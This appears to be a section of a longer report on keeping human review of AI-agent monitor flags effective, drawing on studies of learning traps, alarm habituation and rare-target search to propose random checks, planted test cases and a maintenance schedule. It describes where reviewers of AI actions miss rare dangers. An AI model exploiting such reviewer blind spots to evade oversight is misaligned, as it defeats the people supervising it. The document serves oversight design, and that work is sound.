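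## Getting an ignored channel heeded again

Suppose the operator of the noisy monitor in the earlier example cuts its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%. The monitor then raises about 590 flags instead of 5,085, and about 15% of them are true instead of 1.8%. The flags are now well worth checking, but a reviewer who stopped opening them months ago will not know this unless someone opens them. The reviewer may notice that the queue is shorter, but that could also mean that the monitor is missing more.

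### Why neglect outlasts the noise

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this problem the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They show that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. A reviewer who overrates a channel keeps checking it and usually soon discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it stops checking and never learns otherwise. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who check a poor-looking option less often without giving it up entirely.

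*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) studied a related *learning trap*, a false belief that survives long experience. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) describes and repeats their experiment. Participants saw cartoon bees that differed in four features, such as the number of legs and the shape of the wings, and chose whether to approach each one. They gained one point for approaching a friendly bee and lost three for approaching a dangerous one. The quarter of bees that were dangerous had a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and a striped body.

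In one experiment, one group found out whether a bee was dangerous only if they approached it. Fewer than 25% of them worked out the full rule for telling which bees were dangerous. Most relied on a single feature and avoided, for example, every six-legged bee, even though half of those were friendly. They earned 8 points for every 16 bees, when they could have earned 12. Another group also saw what would have happened with the bees they avoided, and most of them learned the full rule. A reviewer can make the same mistake by skipping all flags about web requests after a few false ones, even if flags about requests to unknown addresses are usually true.

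People in the trap may also think the world is worse than it is. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which 101 participants estimated what share of the bees were dangerous. The true share was 25%. The average estimate was 36% among people who saw an outcome only when they approached a bee and 28% among those who saw every outcome, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

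Noise alone does not create the trap. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which three quarters of the bees took away one point and the rest gave three. This is closer to a noisy channel, where most checks waste a little time and a few are useful. Among people who saw only the outcomes of their own approaches, the odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as in the original version. Li and colleagues suggest that losses made people more attentive. A simpler explanation is that someone who relies on one feature in this version approaches too many bees and sees a point lost for each mistake. Likewise, a reviewer gets evidence of the mistake after opening too many flags but not after opening too few.

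Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing an improved channel, in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*. They changed the task's rule after 64 bees and then showed participants another 96. Among participants who saw an outcome only when they approached a bee, 21 had settled on a one-feature rule that made them avoid every bee affected by the change. None of the 21 noticed the change, and 19 kept their old rule to the end.

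In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues told 102 new participants at the start that the bees' behaviour might change once. The warning helped people who had already learned the full rule, but 93% of those in the same trap as before still kept their old rule. An operator who only announces that a monitor may have improved should therefore not expect much effect. A specific notice, such as "since Monday, about 15% of these flags have been true", gives reviewers more information than the participants had, but the experiment did not test this kind of notice.

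### Random checks

An operator can escape the trap by having software choose some flags at random and requiring someone to check them. Rich and Gureckis (2015) simulated this with a computer model of how people learn categories. When the model received feedback only on the cases it approached, it developed a lasting bias because it learned too little about the cases it avoided. It developed no bias when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen cases.

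This simulation result is weaker evidence than a test on people. The same simulations predicted that making the cases more distinctive, or sometimes hiding a feature, would help learners given enough time. According to Lee and colleagues, neither worked when Rich and Gureckis later tried them on people. Random checks have somewhat better support because most people avoided the trap when they saw every outcome, but no group in the experiments saw a random sample of outcomes.

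Checking 5% of the 590 flags in the improved channel means about 30 checks. The table compares these with 30 checks in the old channel, using the earlier figures of 5 minutes per check and 200 minutes saved per true flag.

| 30 random checks | Old channel (1.8% true) | Improved channel (15% true) |
|---|---|---|
| True flags expected | about 0.5 | 4 or 5 |
| Chance of finding three or more | under 2% | about 85% |
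| Minutes spent checking | 150 | 150 |
| Minutes of repair work saved, on average | about 110 | about 900 |

Three or more true flags are therefore good evidence that the channel has improved. If it has not, the checks take about 40 minutes more than they save, which is a small loss for finding out. Denrell and March warn that protecting people against giving up too early also makes them persist longer with options that really are poor. Fixing the number of checks in advance limits how long they persist.

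Reviewers should not choose which flags to check, because someone who distrusts flags about web requests will pick others. Purely random selection can miss rare types. If a type makes up 2% of the flags, 30 random checks have a 55% chance of including none of them. The operator should set a minimum number of checks for each important type and report results by type. The reviewers who neglect the channel should do some of the checks themselves, since a true case they have found will probably convince them more than a number in someone else's report.

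### Rare dangers after filtering

The low-prevalence effect can make even attentive reviewers miss rare dangers. In an artificial baggage-screening task that Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The effect can be large among experts too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common.

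*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but rarity had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from other things. Smaller studies found larger increases in the evidence people demanded, so the average increase may be exaggerated.

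Whether filtering makes this problem worse depends on what the filter removes. Removing false flags raises the share of remaining flags that are true, which should help, but even 15% is within the 1% to 30% range that Caruso and colleagues classify as low. A filter that blocks dangerous actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does, makes dangerous actions rarer among those left to review. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous and the filter blocks 90 of those, only about one in 10,000 of the remaining actions is dangerous.

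How often each type of danger appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but an operator still should not assume that reviewers who catch common dangers will catch a kind they see once a year.

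#### Retraining with known targets

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce these misses, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was a short burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback. The burst also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues, who ran the T-among-Ls search described earlier, compared such a burst with known targets spread throughout the session. Both improved detection about equally. False alarms did not increase, but the task was so simple that people rarely made any. Spreading out the planted cases suits a working channel better because it interrupts reviewers less and lets the operator track their performance over time.

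Three further experiments show the limits of this method:

- When people searched for two different targets and all the planted cases showed one of them, detection improved for that target and not for the other.
- Eye tracking suggested that people did not inspect more of each image. They looked first at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often.
- Planting still helped without feedback, but only for the target that appeared in 80% of the planted cases. With feedback, people also improved somewhat at finding the other target.

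The gains were modest. In the last of these experiments, planting cases raised average detection from 69% to 74%, so people still missed about a quarter of the targets. An operator who plants cases to keep reviewers alert should cover every important type of danger and show reviewers their misses immediately.

Airports already do much of this through threat image projection. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at airports without it. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and data on screeners' performance are classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the planted images help.

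Adding a second reader is an alternative to inserting known cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed fewer targets than individuals. The evidence is mixed, though, because using two searchers was one of the measures that failed for Wolfe and colleagues.

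#### How many planted cases a channel can take

Planting cannot rescue a noisy channel. Suppose the operator of the original monitor wants 10% of its flags to be true or planted. If a channel has *N* flags, *T* of them true, and the target share is *s*, the number of cases to plant is

*x* = (*s* × *N* − *T*) / (1 − *s*)

With 5,085 flags, 90 of them true, this gives (508.5 − 90) / 0.9 = 465 planted cases. Checking them would add 2,325 minutes of work and prevent no harm. Only 1.8% of the real flags would be true, as before, and 84% of the dangers that reviewers found would be tests. Reviewers who noticed this might start to assume that a dangerous-looking flag is a test.

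Once the noise is gone, planting takes little time compared with what the channel saves. Raising the share in the improved channel from 15% to 20% takes about 35 planted cases, or 175 minutes of checking, while the channel saves about 15,000 minutes overall. The operator should therefore reduce the noise first and then use planting to keep reviewers alert.

### Other ways to restore attention

*Changing how warnings look* prevented about two thirds of the decline in correct rejections in a field test, the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues. However, the appearance varied from the start, so the experiment tested whether variation prevents neglect, not whether it brings back people who have already stopped reading. More than a third of those warnings called for rejection, whereas in a channel where 1.8% of flags are true, a new look could draw attention to flags that reviewers are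 right to ignore.

*Telling reviewers how each flag turned out* addresses the learning trap, since people who saw every outcome mostly avoided it. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which frequently comparing people's earnings with the best possible earnings helped more of them avoid the trap. Reviewers could similarly get a regular report of how many true flags they opened and how many they left unopened. For code review, Yu and colleagues propose a dashboard that shows each reviewer's approval rate next to the defects found later, but they did not test it.

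The timing of such reports may matter. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity made people more reluctant to report a target when they received feedback after every trial than when they received none. They think this is because most of the feedback confirms that nothing was there. Feedback at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but that evidence comes from a single publication. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers about missed dangers at once and summarise everything else weekly, though no one seems to have tested this. Some experiments reduced misses by falsely telling people that they had overlooked targets, but an operator who did this would risk losing reviewers' trust in accurate reports too.

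Giving grave signals a separate channel has only indirect support. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites work by Menneer and colleagues, who found that people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for one type than when everyone searched for all of them. The experiments by Vance and colleagues also suggest that habituation to one message spreads less to another that looks different and needs a different response. But Keller and Rice found that people treated a perfect aid much like the unreliable one next to it, so reviewers may distrust the new channel too if it comes from the same monitor.

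A separate channel also has to stay small and accurate. The 200 file-deletion flags in the earlier example, 30% of which were true, would be good candidates for it. If every team can add the alerts it considers important, the new channel will soon resemble the old one. The operator should add a type of alert only after random checks have shown how often alerts of that type are true.

*Rotating reviewers* is often recommended, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Yu and colleagues recommend it so that no one person reviews too much of the agents' code. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. They also suggest a break, rotation or retraining for people who miss planted errors. Neither group tested rotation. Time away could plausibly help, because participants in the app-store experiment partly recovered after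 a day or more without warnings. But habituation often returns faster after each recovery, so the benefit may shrink each time.

Moving a reviewer from one agent's work to another's may not be enough. Among people who had reviewed code from several agents, Yu and colleagues found that approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for three of the agents. If this rise reflects habituation, reviewers became habituated to agents' code in general. But the agents may all have improved, and very few people had reviewed enough code from two agents to allow a direct comparison. Until there is better evidence, rotating reviewers to a different kind of work is the safer choice.

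Google routinely *withdraws channels that fail their tests*, disabling a code check if too many developers mark its comments as not useful. It has not published a controlled comparison of how developers respond to the remaining checks with and without this rule. Keller and Rice's result suggests that removing a poor source could help people trust the good ones beside it. But removing a source also removes its true signals, such as the 30 among the 4,885 weaker flags in the earlier example.

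An operator who withdraws a channel can also fall into a learning trap, because nobody will see whether the channel improves. The monitor should therefore keep recording the withdrawn type of flag without showing it to reviewers. Someone can then check a random sample occasionally and restore that type if enough of the flags are true.

### A maintenance schedule

The proposed schedule below is for a channel with about 590 flags a month, about 15% of them true. Its sample sizes come from the calculations in this section and the earlier formula for planted signals. Operators of other channels would need to recalculate them.

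| What to measure | How often | Result that calls for action | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to check all flags | Weekly | More than reviewers have available | Rank or cut flags, or add reviewers |
| Share of flags that are true, from 30 random checks | Monthly | One true flag or none | Check 30 more, then look for the type that got worse |
| Reviewers' detection of 39 planted signals | Quarterly | At least eight fewer caught than in the first quarter | Compare responses by workload, repetition and signal type to find the cause |
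| The monitor's detection of 200 known dangerous actions | Quarterly, and after any change to the monitor | At least seven points lower than in the first test | Reverse the change or lower the threshold for the types it missed |
| Share of withdrawn flags that are true, from 30 random checks of each type | Quarterly | Three or more true flags | Return the type to the queue and tell reviewers why |
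| A model's response to 300 valid and 300 wrong corrections | Before releasing each new version | Acceptance of valid corrections at least seven points lower, or of wrong ones at least seven points higher | Hold back the version and check the balance of its training data |

The monthly check has a good chance of catching a serious decline. If the share of true flags fell back to 1.8%, 30 checks would find at most one true flag about 90% of the time. If the share stayed at 15%, this would happen in only about one month in twenty. The check is less sensitive to small changes, so the operator should also add up the results over several months.

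The tests of the reviewers and the monitor use the first result as the baseline because comparing each quarter only with the previous one could hide a slow decline. If reviewers caught 31 of 39 planted signals in the first quarter, a drop of eight or more, to 23 or fewer, would call for action. If they then caught 27 and later 23, neither quarterly drop would reach eight, but detection would have fallen from 79% to 59%. The planted signals need the same mix of difficulty each time, and over the year they should cover the types that reviewers rarely see.

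Even if nothing has changed, the monthly checks alone will produce a false alarm in about one of every seven quarters. Repeating a failed check before making large changes reduces this problem. Two checks in a row would fail only about once in 400 times if the true share were still 15%, but about four times in five if it had fallen back to 1.8%. If a check reveals that someone overlooked a grave danger, the operator should act without waiting for a second round.
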